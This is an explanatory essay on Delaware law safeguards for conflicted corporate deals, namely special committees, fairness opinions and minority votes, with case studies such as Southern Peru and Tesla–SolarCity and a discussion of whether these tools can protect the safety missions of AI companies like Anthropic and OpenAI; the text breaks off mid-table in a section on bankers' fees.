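# Special committees, fairness opinions and minority votes: can they protect the safety missions of AI companies?

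## Conflicted deals and the people they can harm

A conflicted deal is a transaction in which someone who can decide or influence the outcome for one side also gains from the other side. Examples include a chief executive leasing her own building to the company she runs, and a parent company buying out the other shareholders of its subsidiary. Such deals are legal and common, and many make good business sense, but they also give insiders a quiet way to take money from their fellow investors. Company law has a handful of procedures for making a conflicted deal resemble an ordinary one. The most developed law on the subject comes from the US state of Delaware, where more than half of American public companies are incorporated.

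These procedures now matter for artificial intelligence too. Several companies that build the most advanced AI systems have promised in their founding legal documents to serve the public as well as their investors, and some of their insiders have large interests on both sides of a deal.

### Bargaining at arm's length

An arm's-length deal is one between unconnected parties who each look after their own interests. If a factory is worth 10 million to its owner and 12 million to a rival, the owner will refuse anything below 10 million and the rival anything above 12 million, so any price they agree on leaves both better off. Because each side can refuse a bad price, no judge or regulator has to work out what the factory is worth.

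*Fixing Freezeouts* (Subramanian, 2005) reduced arm's-length dealing between companies to approval by a board and approval by shareholders, both with no interest in the other side. When one company buys another, these approvals constrain the price only if the buyer wants a low price and the seller a high one.

Suppose one shareholder, called the controller, owns 40% of company A and has enough influence over its board to direct the company. The others are called minority shareholders, even though together they hold 60%. The controller also owns all of company B. A buys an asset worth 100 from B for 150.

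A loses 50. Its shareholders bear that loss in proportion to their holdings, so the minority bears 30 and the controller 20. But B gains 50, and the controller owns all of B.

| | Through A | Through B | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | −20 | +50 | +30 |
| Minority shareholders of A | −30 | 0 | −30 |

More generally, if the controller owns a fraction *s* of the buyer and *t* of the seller, and the buyer overpays by *D*, the controller's net gain is (*t* − *s*) × *D*. Here that is (1 − 0.4) × 50 = 30. The controller gains when a wrong price moves value to the company in which they own the larger fraction, so a controller who owns more of the buyer gains when the buyer underpays. If the two fractions are equal, the controller gains nothing from a wrong price.

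A conflicted deal can also destroy value, not just transfer it. Suppose the asset is worth 100 to B but only 80 to A, which has less use for it. An honest buyer in A's position would not pay even 100. If A pays 150, it loses 70, of which the minority bears 42 and the controller 28. The controller also gains 50 through B and comes out 22 ahead, so the person who decides has a financial reason to go ahead even though the two companies together lose 20.

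Whether a 40% shareholder controls a company depends on what else the shareholder has. Under Delaware's court decisions, as the law firm Faegre Drinker summarises them, a shareholder typically controls a company by holding more than half the votes or by actually controlling its business affairs. For the second route, the present Delaware Code requires a shareholder who has neither a majority nor the right to choose most of the board to hold at least a third of the votes and have managerial authority, and the two together must amount to the power of a majority owner. So a 40% holder who also runs A as chief executive may well count as a controller, but a pension fund that holds 40% and leaves the managers alone would not.

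### How it happens in practice

Economists call moving value out of a company to the person who controls it tunnelling, a term first used for the stripping of Czech companies. *Tunnelling* (Johnson, La Porta and colleagues, 2000) divides it into two kinds. In the first, the controller takes resources out of the company through asset sales at skewed prices, cheap loan guarantees, excessive pay or business opportunities that the company should have had. In the second, the controller increases his own share of the company at the other shareholders' expense without moving any assets. One way to do this is a freezeout, in which the controller forces the minority shareholders to sell him their shares.

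Their cases are troubling because they come from rich countries with working courts. The Peronnet family controlled a French company of the same name. The family set up a second company, which it owned alone, to build a warehouse and lease it to the first. A minority shareholder sued and lost. The French court found a legitimate business purpose and did not examine whether the rent was fair. In Germany, Volkswagen, which held 75% of the carmaker Audi, bought out a small shareholder at 145 marks a share, based on a valuation that Volkswagen had supplied. Two weeks later it paid 220 marks a share for a bank's 14% stake. The small shareholder sued and lost, since under German law at the time Volkswagen owed the minority no duty of loyalty.

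The Audi case also shows a limit of the example of A and B, in which everyone knows the asset is worth 100. In real deals nobody knows the true value, and the controller usually has the best information.

### Duties and the two court tests

American law is stricter about loyalty than about care. Directors owe the company and its shareholders both duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and decide as attentively as an ordinarily careful person would. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests above their own. Controllers also owe a duty of loyalty, and under the Delaware Code they can owe damages for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, but not for carelessness alone.

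How closely a judge looks at a deal depends on which test applies. The lenient one is the business judgment rule, under which a court does not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with care. Simpson and Brody explain in *The Evolving Role of Special Committees in M&A Transactions* that the court presumes the directors behaved properly and, unless the challenger proves otherwise, upholds any decision that had a rational business purpose. If A had bought its overpriced asset from a stranger, a shareholder who sued would very probably lose.

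The strictest Delaware test is entire fairness, which normally applies when a controller is on both sides of a deal or most of the board has a conflict. The defendants then carry the burden of proof and must normally show that both the process and the price were fair. On process, judges look at who chose the timing, how the parties negotiated, what they disclosed and how the approvals came about. On price, they look at assets, earnings, market value and prospects. Under this test, A's directors could not justify paying 150.

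Delaware's Supreme Court has observed that the choice between the two often determines who wins. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the same court found that a buyout of UOP's minority shareholders by its majority shareholder, Signal Companies, failed the fairness test. The judges added in a footnote that the result could have been entirely different if UOP had appointed an independent committee of its outside directors to bargain with Signal.

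### Four safeguards

A board can appoint a special committee of directors without a conflict to negotiate, approve or refuse a conflicted deal. The committee's independent advisers are lawyers and bankers who work for it and have no loyalty to the controller. A fairness opinion is a letter in which an adviser, usually an investment bank, gives its view that a deal's price is fair from a financial point of view. Minority approval means that a deal goes ahead only if a majority of the minority shareholders' votes favours it. Lawyers often call this a majority-of-the-minority vote.

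In terms of Subramanian's two elements, the committee stands in for the independent board and the vote for the independent shareholders. Advisers estimate the value because the price no longer comes from bargaining between two self-interested parties. Companies that use these procedures get more lenient treatment from courts and, since 2025, under a Delaware statute.

Subramanian compared two freezeouts. In August 2004, two sisters who held 73% of the votes in Cox Communications offered the minority $32 a share, 16% above the market price. A committee of three independent directors asked for $38, broke off talks several times over four months, and settled at $34.75, a premium of 26%. In January 2005, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered to buy the 18% of Fox Entertainment that it did not already own, and announced that it might proceed even without the approval of Fox's committee. Its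 final premium was 17.6%. At the Cox premium, Fox's minority would have received $504 million more. The deals were in different businesses and some of the gap surely has other causes, so the comparison cannot isolate the value of a committee's veto, but the sum gives an idea of how much minority shareholders have at stake in the procedure.

### Companies with a mission

Everyone in these stories wanted money. Some companies also exist, at least on paper, for something else.

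In an ordinary corporation, only the shareholders can elect, remove and sue the directors, so nearly all the pressure on a board is to serve the shareholders' returns. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors have a broader duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires them to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit named in the company's charter. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. In his example, Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by turning down so high a price, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, whereas a PBC's board could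 also have considered what the sale would mean for the forum.

Directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit is weaker than it sounds. They owe nothing to the people the public benefit is meant to serve, who cannot sue. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million, if that is less. A balancing decision passes if it is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock, even a great deal of it, does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in these decisions.

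A nonprofit has no shareholders to pay profits to, and its board must pursue its stated purpose. When a nonprofit parent has the right to choose a company's directors, that purpose takes priority over the business. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation holds only 26% of the company that makes ChatGPT but appoints, and can replace, the company's entire board.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, chose a third arrangement on top of PBC status. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that carries no claim on profits but elects four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public that November, the founders also have 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Read literally, Delaware's definition of a controlling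 stockholder seems to cover the Trust as well as the founders, because it includes anyone with the right to choose most of the board, though the drafters presumably had people with a financial stake in mind.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the fullest explanation of why these protections matter. It focuses on externalities, which are a transaction's effects, good or bad, on people who are not party to it. The general public has no contract with an AI company and cannot negotiate or leave as a customer can, yet it would suffer from a catastrophic accident or a stolen model. Laws and social norms restrain other industries with large externalities, but Anthropic believes they have not caught up with AI. The company expects the Trust to stay out of everyday commercial choices and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure that leaders check a new model for catastrophic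 risks even when rushing it to market would be more profitable.

In December 2024, OpenAI wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted conventional shares. A public benefit corporation (PBC) could issue those shares and still name the mission in its charter.

A company can also give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Musk's AI company xAI began as a Nevada PBC in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. The wording of a company's mission matters too. A critic in Fortune (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity, does not mention safety, which makes it hard to hold a board accountable for safety.

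A broad purpose can even help insiders accused of self-dealing. Johnson and colleagues noted that shareholders are less likely to win a self-dealing case where courts also weigh the interests of employees, creditors and the wider community, because the insider has more ways to defend the deal. The same latitude protects a director who turns down profit for the sake of safety.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, described the practical problem as who gets to say no when commercial interests conflict with a company's mission. Company law has developed rules over four decades on who can refuse a conflicted deal, but it did so for people like A's minority shareholders, who lost 30 and whom a court can compensate with 30. Can a committee, an adviser, a banker's letter or a vote also protect a company's mission?

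## Special committees of independent directors

The special committee comes first among the safeguards because someone has to negotiate a price before anyone can assess it or vote on it. A few directors without a conflict take over one decision from a board whose other members have reasons to favour the controller. How much they can achieve depends on a series of choices, several of which the board makes before the committee first meets.

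### How a committee does its work

The board has to decide whether it needs a committee and when to form it. According to *Special Negotiating Committees* (2007), a guide for companies' in-house lawyers, Delaware judges closely examine how boards handle conflicts, and a board that neglects the matter risks a lawsuit. It is better to form the committee early, because a controller's proposal usually arrives with a price, a form of payment and a timetable, and a committee that starts work after the full board has discussed these terms can do little more than adjust them. A committee can be useful even if no director has a conflict. Simpson and Brody note that when an outside buyer wants the company's managers as partners, a small committee can supervise those managers day by day, which a full board cannot do.

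The board then writes the committee's mandate, a formal resolution listing what the committee may do. A committee told only to "evaluate" a proposal can study it, take advice and give an opinion. In Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Awards $1.2 Billion Under Entire Fairness Standard*, lawyers advise also letting the committee reject any proposal, negotiate all the terms and consider alternatives. A careful board also promises in the resolution not to approve the deal unless the committee recommends it. Without that promise, the rest of the board can ignore the committee's refusal.

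The committee hires its own lawyers and bankers at the company's expense, because the company's usual advisers often work for the controller too and hope to keep doing so.

Information is harder to come by. Directors have a duty to gather all the material information they can reasonably obtain, but in a conflicted deal the controller's own people hold much of it, and they also write the forecasts behind any valuation. In a column that the Shareholder Forum (2013) republished, the law professor Steven Davidoff described an offer for the fruit company Dole Food that had just been made by David Murdock, its chairman and chief executive, who already owned 40% of it. The offer required approval from a special committee and from a majority of the other shareholders, and Dole appointed independent directors, who bargained with Murdock. Two years later a Delaware judge found that Murdock's second-in-command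 had misled them with forecasts that were deliberately too low, and held both men liable for about $148 million.

A committee also needs freedom to seek other buyers. Easterwood, Singer and colleagues, in *Controlling the Conflict of Interest in Management Buyouts*, studied 184 attempts from 1978 to 1988 by managers to buy the companies they ran. Managers raised their bids more when a rival bidder appeared than after negotiating with the board or facing a shareholders' lawsuit, and the selling shareholders earned more when managers had to compete. Rival bids were less common where the managers already owned a lot of shares. A majority owner is the extreme case, since nobody can buy the company if that owner will not sell. The committee can then only propose a different deal with the same controller or leave things as they are.

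### Why the power to refuse does most of the work

In the earlier example, company A's controller wants it to pay 150 for an asset worth 100. If A's committee can refuse the deal, A loses nothing when talks break down, so the committee never has a reason to agree to more than 100. If the controller can push the deal through whatever the committee decides, A loses 50 when talks break down. The committee then does better for A by accepting an offer to settle at 140, even though A still loses 40. The directors may be just as honest and well advised in both cases, but they get a worse result in the second because A is worse off if they refuse.

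In 1986 the French group Alcatel, which held 43% of the American telecoms company Lynch Communication Systems, bid for the rest. Lynch's committee of independent directors thought the offers too low. Alcatel then made a final bid of $15.50 a share and said it was ready to go straight to the shareholders at a lower price, and the committee gave in. In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems* (1994) the Delaware Supreme Court held that a committee in that position had no real power to refuse, and gave Alcatel no credit for the committee's approval.

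A committee's other powers and resources matter largely because they make a refusal informed or credible. An adviser's valuation helps members recognise a price they should reject. An alternative to the deal makes it easier to reject that price, and a mandate to negotiate lets members say what price they would accept. Most of the time they only need to threaten to refuse, as the Cox Communications committee did by breaking off talks.

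Refusing a freezeout, however, leaves the controller in place, and the controller may then cut the dividend, replace the directors at the next election or make another offer when the share price is lower. A committee anxious about lawsuits can also block a deal that would have left both sides better off, and shareholders seldom sue over a deal that never happened.

### What independence means

Delaware lawyers ask whether each committee member is disinterested and independent (Wachtell Lipton, *2024 Going Private Guide*, 2025). A director is disinterested if she gets nothing from the deal that the other shareholders do not also get. She is independent if she has no financial or personal tie to the controller strong enough to sway her. Such a tie can be a job, a consulting contract, a joint investment or a marriage.

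Friendship is the most disputed kind of tie. In *Beam v. Stewart* (2004) the Delaware Supreme Court held that moving in the same social circle as Martha Stewart was not enough to disqualify directors of her company. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016) the same court found good reason to doubt the independence of a director who owned a private plane jointly with her husband and the controller of the games company Zynga. Judges ask how much the tie matters to the particular director, so a fee too small to matter to a billionaire may disqualify someone who lives on it. Since 2025 a Delaware statute has presumed that many directors of listed companies are independent.

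Neither test covers how a director was chosen. In a controlled company the controller's votes elect the whole board, so if election by the controller counted as a tie, no director could sit on a committee. Delaware's courts therefore do not treat nomination or election by the controller as disqualifying on its own. That rule is legally hard to avoid, but directors still have an incentive to please the controller, who decides whether they keep their seats. A director who embarrasses one controller may also not get many board invitations from others.

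Independence removes reasons to side with the controller, but it does not give directors a reason to fight for anyone else. Committee members usually receive the same fee whether they negotiate for eight months or sign in the second week. They have a legal duty of loyalty to the company and all its shareholders, but the tests used to select them cannot identify who will be stubborn in carrying it out. A director who owns many shares has some motive to hold out for a better price, because a bad one costs her money too, but her shares give her no similar motive to defend a purpose other than money.

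In *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017), the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Assaf Hamdani proposed letting minority shareholders choose some of the independent directors, or at least have substantial influence over who is elected and retained. These directors would have a special role only in conflicted decisions, where the controller's interests and the minority's diverge. The controller would otherwise continue to set the company's strategy. Italy already requires listed companies to reserve at least one board seat for a candidate from the minority's list.

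Opponents worry that directors backed by minority shareholders will cause friction in the boardroom and answer to whichever hedge fund organised the votes. Limiting these directors' role to conflicted deals removes much of the friction. It does less about the hedge fund's influence, and the fund may accept a poor price if it comes quickly. A single minority-backed director can also be outvoted, because a committee decides by majority, though they can still ask awkward questions.

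### Southern Peru: a committee that bargained badly

Grupo México held 54% of the shares and 63% of the votes in Southern Peru Copper, a mining company listed in New York. In February 2004 Grupo México proposed selling Southern Peru its 99.15% stake in Minera México, a Mexican mining company in financial trouble, in exchange for 72.3 million new Southern Peru shares. Those shares were worth $3.05 billion at the time, but Minera had no market price.

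The board appointed four well-qualified directors to a committee. According to Holland's appeal judgment in *Americas Mining Corporation v. Theriault* (2012), they were a lawyer with a background in takeovers, an economist with a doctorate from Wharton, a manager who had run multi-billion-dollar companies, and a former government official who had co-founded an investment bank. Grupo México had nominated three of them, one on the recommendation of Peruvian pension funds that owned much of the publicly traded stock. That nomination was close to what Bebchuk and Hamdani propose, except that the controller still made it. The law firm Jones Day noted in *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms $2 Billion Damages Award* (2012) that nobody challenged the committee's independence.

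The committee's mandate was weak. The resolution gave it the "duty and sole purpose" of evaluating the proposal and let it hire advisers, but gave it no express power to negotiate and no authority to look at other options. The committee hired the law firm Latham & Watkins, the bank Goldman Sachs and a firm of mining consultants, who visited Minera's mines and adjusted its managers' forecasts.

In June 2004 Goldman presented its first valuations. Some used discounted cash flow, a method that adds up the cash a business is expected to produce, reduced for delay and risk.

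| How Goldman valued Minera's equity | Result |
|---|---|
| Cash flow, managers' own forecasts, most favourable assumptions | $3.05 billion |
| Cash flow, consultants' forecasts, most favourable assumptions | $2.41 billion |
| Cash flow, consultants' forecasts, middle assumptions | $1.7 billion |
| Market ratios borrowed from Southern Peru | $1.1 to $1.7 billion |
| What Grupo México's own share price implied | $0.2 to $1.3 billion |

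Grupo México was by then asking for about $3.1 billion. Goldman's summary for the committee compared the $3.1 billion Southern Peru would give with the value of the asset it would receive, which was no more than $1.7 billion.

The committee should have refused at this point. Instead, because it apparently believed that the stock market overvalued Southern Peru's own shares, it asked whether the exchange was fair when both companies were valued by the same method. Suppose a company's shares trade at 100, and a cash-flow model values both those shares and the target at 60. On a relative view, swapping one for the other is fair. But the company could have sold its shares for 100 in cash, so it has given up 100 for something worth 60.

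The defendants in *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation Shareholder Derivative Litigation* argued that similar mining companies should be valued by the same method. The trial judge, Strine (2011), accepted that directors may sometimes act on a belief that the market is wrong. He did not allow it in this case because everyone agreed that Southern Peru could get cash for its shares at the market price.

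Even the relative method did not produce the number that Grupo México wanted. The committee's side then raised Minera's forecast cash flows but not Southern Peru's. The market valued Southern Peru at a higher multiple of earnings, so the committee's side applied that multiple to Minera's earnings for the bottom of the range and set the top higher still. A special dividend closed the remaining gap.

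After eight months the payment had come down from 72.3 million shares to 67.2 million, but the share price had risen enough that the smaller number was still worth $3.1 billion. The committee also agreed to fix the number of shares instead of their value, although it expected the price to climb. By the time the deal closed, in April 2005, the shares were worth $3.75 billion. The members could have withdrawn their recommendation before the vote, but they left it in place even though Southern Peru had by then beaten its forecast for the year by 37% and Minera had not done the same.

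Strine blamed both the committee's mandate and a mindset that, he wrote, too often afflicts even people acting in good faith. The members could only evaluate one proposal and assumed that Grupo México would consider no other, so they looked for a way to justify it. He suggested that they could have invited Grupo México to buy Southern Peru at a premium to the market price they thought generous, insisted on a price that reflected what Minera was worth by itself, or told the controller to "go mine himself".

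He put Minera's value at about $2.4 billion and awarded the difference, $1.347 billion. Interest brought the total to $2.03 billion, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in August 2012. If we count the shares as cash and apply the formula from the example of A and B, Grupo México's net gain from the overpayment was roughly $620 million, because it owned 54% of the buyer and bore that share of the loss.

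Southern Peru had used most of the standard safeguards. Pillsbury's *In re Southern Peru Copper Corporation* lists disinterested and sophisticated directors, separate advisers, a fairness opinion and a supermajority shareholder vote. A broader mandate for the committee would surely have helped, but it might not have been enough, because the committee could already say no and knew in June that the price was bad.

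### SolarCity: no committee and a fair price

In 2016 Tesla paid $2.6 billion in its own shares for SolarCity, a solar energy company that two of Elon Musk's cousins had founded. Musk was Tesla's chief executive. According to McGuireWoods' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Tesla’s 2016 Acquisition of SolarCity* (2023), he held about 22% of each company and sat on both boards. Tesla's directors had first discussed buying a solar company in March 2015, as Potter Anderson's *In re Tesla Motors, Inc. S’holder Litig* relates. They did not appoint a special committee. (Tesla and SpaceX each appointed one in 2026.)

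Musk owned nearly equal stakes in Tesla and SolarCity, so by the formula, if Tesla overpaid, his gain as a SolarCity shareholder would be almost cancelled by his loss as a Tesla shareholder. He still had a conflict of interest, because a takeover could rescue a business his family had built. The shareholders who sued him based their case on the claim that SolarCity was insolvent, and they sought more than $13 billion, five times the price of the deal.

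The trial judge in the litigation over Tesla's acquisition of SolarCity did not decide whether Musk controlled Tesla. Justia's *In Re Tesla Motors, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* explains that he assumed Musk did, which meant the deal had to meet the entire fairness test, and found that it passed. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously agreed in June 2023. According to Baker Botts' *Entire Fairness*, the appeal judges criticized some of the trial judge's decision but repeated that price matters most in a test that weighs process and price together. They also accepted that a board can have legitimate reasons for not using both a committee and a minority vote, the full set of protections for a controller's deal, as Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Tesla’s Acquisition of SolarCity as “Entirely Fair”* reports.

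Tesla's shareholders therefore got a fair price without a committee, in the view of the judges who heard the evidence. But because there was no committee, Musk had to defend the deal through a full trial and an appeal that ended seven years after the purchase. The title of a memorandum by Weinstein, Richter and Epstein (2023), *Entire Fairness Can be Satisfied Without Use of a Special Committee*, states the lesson, but few lawyers would advise a client to rely on it. The entire fairness test might not even apply to the case today, because under the present Delaware Code a 22% holder can count as a controller only with the right to choose most of the board.

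### What the studies found

*Shareholder Wealth Effects and Bid Negotiation in Freeze-Out Deals* (Bates, Lemmon and Linck, 2004) provides broader evidence than the two lawsuits. It examines freezeouts, in which controllers bid for the shares they do not own, and measures how the two sides split the surplus, the extra value investors saw in the deal when it was announced. Minorities got more than their proportional share, which would be 30% of the surplus for a minority owning 30% of the company. The pattern of revised and failed bids also suggested that minorities and those acting for them had real bargaining power. Bates and colleagues concluded that legal standards and economic incentives are enough to deter controllers from abusing a freezeout.

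That is the most favorable result in this literature, but it depends on the share price just before the bid, and the controller chooses when to bid. *Do insiders time management buyouts and freezeouts to buy undervalued targets?* (Harford, Stanfield and Zhang, 2018) presents evidence that managers and controllers time their bids for when the shares are cheap. Suppose shares worth 30 are trading at 20 and the controller pays 27. The 35% gain on announcement looks generous, but the minority still sells for less than its shares are worth. The result also reflects the combined effect of committees, lawsuits and judges, so it does not isolate the committee's contribution.

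Matthew Cain and Steven Davidoff came closer to that in *Form Over Substance?*, a study of the 103 management buyouts announced from 2003 to 2009. In a management buyout, the company's own executives are among the buyers. The study measured the premium, the amount by which the offer exceeds the market price. In the column on Dole, Davidoff reported that buyouts with an independent committee paid premiums 14% higher on average. Where the board bargained actively and won a contract that protected shareholders, premiums were 15% higher than under weaker contracts. Low opening bids were also more likely to fail where the contract was strong, which suggests that some boards did refuse them. Requiring a majority of the minority's votes made no significant difference. Nor did a go-shop clause, which lets a company look for better offers after it has announced a deal. If rivals raise bids as much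 as Easterwood and colleagues found, the committee probably needs to find those rivals before it signs.

Davidoff's column doesn't make clear whether 14% means a relative increase or percentage points. A typical premium of, say, 30% would rise to about 34% on the first reading and 44% on the second.

But he also found that premiums were 9.4% higher when the directors had started the sale, and 12.8% higher when an outside bidder had, than when the managers had. The managers' advantage appeared even where there was a committee. The law professor Iman Anabtawi gives a reason in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Predatory Management Buyouts*. A committee replaces the people with a conflict on the selling side, but the buyers still know the company better than even an honest committee does, and can use that knowledge to pay too little.

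There is a deeper difficulty with comparing deals that had committees with deals that did not. Nobody hands out committees at random. Boone and Mulherin (2017), in *Who monitors the monitor?*, made the choice itself their subject. They took 845 takeovers from 2003 to 2007, a period of close scrutiny of American boards and of many management buyouts, and found that the use of committees varied systematically with the kind of deal. Boards tend to appoint them where the conflict is worst, and in those deals the shareholders would have done badly anyway. Here is an invented example with 200 deals, in which a committee always adds 4 points to the premium:

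| | Premium without a committee | Premium with a committee | Deals without | Deals with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild conflict | 30% | 34% | 80 | 20 |
| Severe conflict | 15% | 19% | 20 | 80 |
| Average of all deals | 27% | 22% | 100 | 100 |

Committees help in every deal here, but the deals with committees pay 5 points less on average because most of them involve severe conflicts. Someone who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that committees do harm.

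Bias can also make committees look more effective than they are. A diligent board may appoint a committee and also bargain harder for unrelated reasons, and a controller who already intends to pay well has little reason to resist a committee. Cain and Davidoff reduced the problem in the table by studying only buyouts in which managers were among the buyers, so that every deal had a conflict. That does not correct for diligent boards or generous buyers, so their 14% is safer to read as an association than as the effect of a committee.

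A change in the law allows a better comparison, because no single board chose it. A controller can carry out a freezeout as a merger, which the company's board must sign, or start with a tender offer to buy directly from each shareholder. In June 2001 a Delaware judge held in *Siliconix* that tender offers were exempt from entire fairness review if they did not coerce or mislead anyone, partly because a shareholder who disliked the price could keep the shares. Mergers remained subject to that review. After that, a controller could bypass a reluctant committee with little legal risk, as News Corporation threatened to do at Fox.

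Subramanian found that minorities earned lower abnormal returns in tender offers than in mergers between 2001 and 2005. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that the wider market does not explain. Restrepo (2013), in *Do Different Standards of Judicial Review Affect the Gains of Minority Shareholders*, tested whether *Siliconix* had caused the gap. The method was to take freezeouts of Delaware companies from January 1996 to June 2005 and compare how the two forms of deal had changed:

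effect = (tender offers after − tender offers before) − (mergers after − mergers before)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both forms of deal equally, such as a weak stock market. For example, if abnormal returns fell from 30% to 22% in tender offers and from 30% to 28% in mergers, the estimated effect would be −6 percentage points. Restrepo's actual estimates were consistently negative and mostly statistically significant, so minority shareholders seem to have lost something.

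Restrepo acknowledges that controllers still chose the form of their own deals. After 2001, those who meant to pay little had a strong reason to choose a tender offer. It is also hard to tell how much of the loss was due to courts and how much to committees. The ruling made it much easier for controllers to ignore a committee's refusal, but it did not change who sat on a committee or what its mandate allowed.

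## Independent advisers and fairness opinions

Southern Peru's committee learned early on from its own bank that Minera was worth far less than the asking price. The committee still agreed to the deal, with a fairness opinion to support its decision, and a judge later found the price far too high. A bank can therefore inform directors without changing what they do, and it can also vouch for an excessive price.

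A committee's lawyers advise it on its powers, its duties and the contract. Its bankers often help to negotiate and usually finish by writing a fairness opinion. Most research on advisers concerns these opinions, because companies publish them and economists can compare hundreds at a time.

### What the bank signs

A fairness opinion is a short letter that a bank writes to the board, usually on the day the directors vote (Calomiris and Hitscherich, 2005, *Banker Fees and Acquisition Premia for Targets in Cash Tender Offers*). The company later files the letter with the securities regulator, along with a description of the valuations behind it.

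The bank commits to less than most readers would assume. It gives no view on whether the price is the best available or whether the deal is wiser than some other strategy. It takes no responsibility for checking the information the company's managers supplied, and it does not advise shareholders how to vote. It also has no duty to update the letter unless its contract requires it. The shares that Southern Peru had promised rose in value by about $650 million between the agreement and the closing, and a letter dated on the day of the agreement could not have accounted for that rise.

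A fairness opinion assesses a deal only "from a financial point of view". A bank giving one on the sale of an AI company with a safety mission would compare the price with the value of the shares. It would consider whether the buyer meant to keep the safety team only if that changed the expected profits.

The word "fair" has no fixed meaning in these opinions. *Fairness Opinions* (Bebchuk and Kahan, 1989), the best-known critique of the practice, notes that bankers use different thresholds in friendly and hostile deals. In a friendly merger, they call a price "fair" if it falls within a range that a reasonable board could accept. When a board wants to fight off a hostile bid, they call the price "inadequate" if they think a better offer is possible. The same price can meet both definitions, so managers can get an opinion that supports them whether they want to sell or resist.

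No law requires a target's board to obtain a fairness opinion, but nearly all boards of listed targets do. Many lawyers trace the practice to *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), in which the Delaware Supreme Court held that a board had breached its duty of care in approving a merger and stressed that the directors had not obtained a fairness opinion. Delaware law also lets directors rely on experts' advice if the reliance is reasonable. A fairness opinion is therefore useful evidence that a board acted with care, but the main concern in a conflicted deal is whether the directors met their duty of loyalty.

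### How wide "fair" can be

The usual way to value a company is the discounted cash flow method that Goldman used for Minera. Its reduction for delay and risk comes from a discount rate, the yearly return that investors would want for taking that much risk. At 10%, 110 next year is worth 100 today. If next year's cash flow is *C*, it grows at a rate *g* for ever and the discount rate is *r*, the sum simplifies:

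value = *C* / (1 + *r*) + *C*(1 + *g*) / (1 + *r*)² + … = *C* / (*r* − *g*)

The formula works only if *r* is larger than *g*. Suppose that next year's cash flow is 100:

| Growth a year | Discount rate 8% | 9% | 10% | 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,667 | 1,429 | 1,250 | 1,111 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 1,667 | 1,429 | 1,250 |
| 4% | 2,500 | 2,000 | 1,667 | 1,429 |

Even if growth is fixed at 3%, the value ranges from 1,250 to 2,000 as the discount rate falls from 11% to 8%. A controller's offer of 1,300 for the whole company is fair if the bank uses rates of 10% to 11%, but too low if it uses 8% to 9%. The value is this sensitive because the formula divides by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. At a discount rate of 8% the gap is five points, so adding one point to the rate cuts the value by a sixth. Bebchuk and Kahan give a similar example, in which two analysts differ by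 two points on both the discount rate and growth, and one arrives at twice the other's value though neither has made a mistake.

Eaton, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Equity*, collected the costs of equity that bankers used in takeovers of American listed companies. The cost of equity is the discount rate for cash that belongs to shareholders. In a random sample of takeovers from 1993 to 2017, 899 had filings with enough detail. The rate averaged 15.25%, and the middle 80% of deals ranged from 10.24% to 22.5%. A cash flow of 100 next year that grows 3% a year forever is worth 1,381 at a rate of 10.24% and 513 at 22.5%.

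A good part of the spread reflects real differences in risk. Utilities averaged about 11%, for example, while the industries with the highest averages were between 16% and 18%. But the bankers' rates were also 0.75 to 3.46 percentage points higher on average than the rates from standard academic models, and the two were only weakly correlated. Nobody can observe the correct rate for a company, so it is hard to call a banker's choice wrong unless it is extreme.

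Another common method is to look at what investors pay for similar companies. If the target earns 80 a year and the banker chooses peers that trade at 15 times earnings, the valuation is 1,200. If the banker chooses peers that trade at 20 times earnings, it is 1,600.

Banks can also define a fair price in different ways. It could be the company's value if it stays independent, the price it would fetch at auction, or the price that two unconnected parties would agree on. For a freezeout, Bebchuk and Kahan include two more definitions, the market price of the minority's shares and the price those shares would fetch if sold as a single block. A bank could add a fraction of the controller's gains to any of these. Banks generally did not disclose which definition they had used. In a 1984 lawsuit over Shell Oil, the estimates ran from $53 to $85 a share, and in a 1985 case about United States Sugar,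 they ran from $52 to $122.

### Who pays the banker, and for what

This room for judgment matters more because bankers have a large stake in the answer in most deals. Calomiris and Hitscherich studied 170 cash takeovers and found that the target's bank earned $4.24 million on average, about 1% of the deal's value. On average only 16% of the fee was payable whether or not the deal closed, and in 65 of the deals none of it was. When Cleveland Electric and Toledo Edison merged in the 1980s, Morgan Stanley stood to receive $3.794 million if the merger closed and $350,000 if it did not.

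Bankers reply that a percentage fee puts them on the shareholders' side, since a higher price means a higher fee. The fee does rise with the price, but the incentive is weak. Suppose a company is worth 400 million on its own, a buyer offers 500 million, and the bank will earn 1% if a deal closes. The bank could advise the board to hold out for 550 million, at some risk that the buyer walks away. Success would raise the bank's fee from 5 million to 5.5 million, but if the buyer left and no other deal closed, the bank would lose the whole fee.

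| | Accept 500 million | Hold out and get 550 million | Hold out and lose the buyer | Worth holding out if the risk of losing the buyer is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
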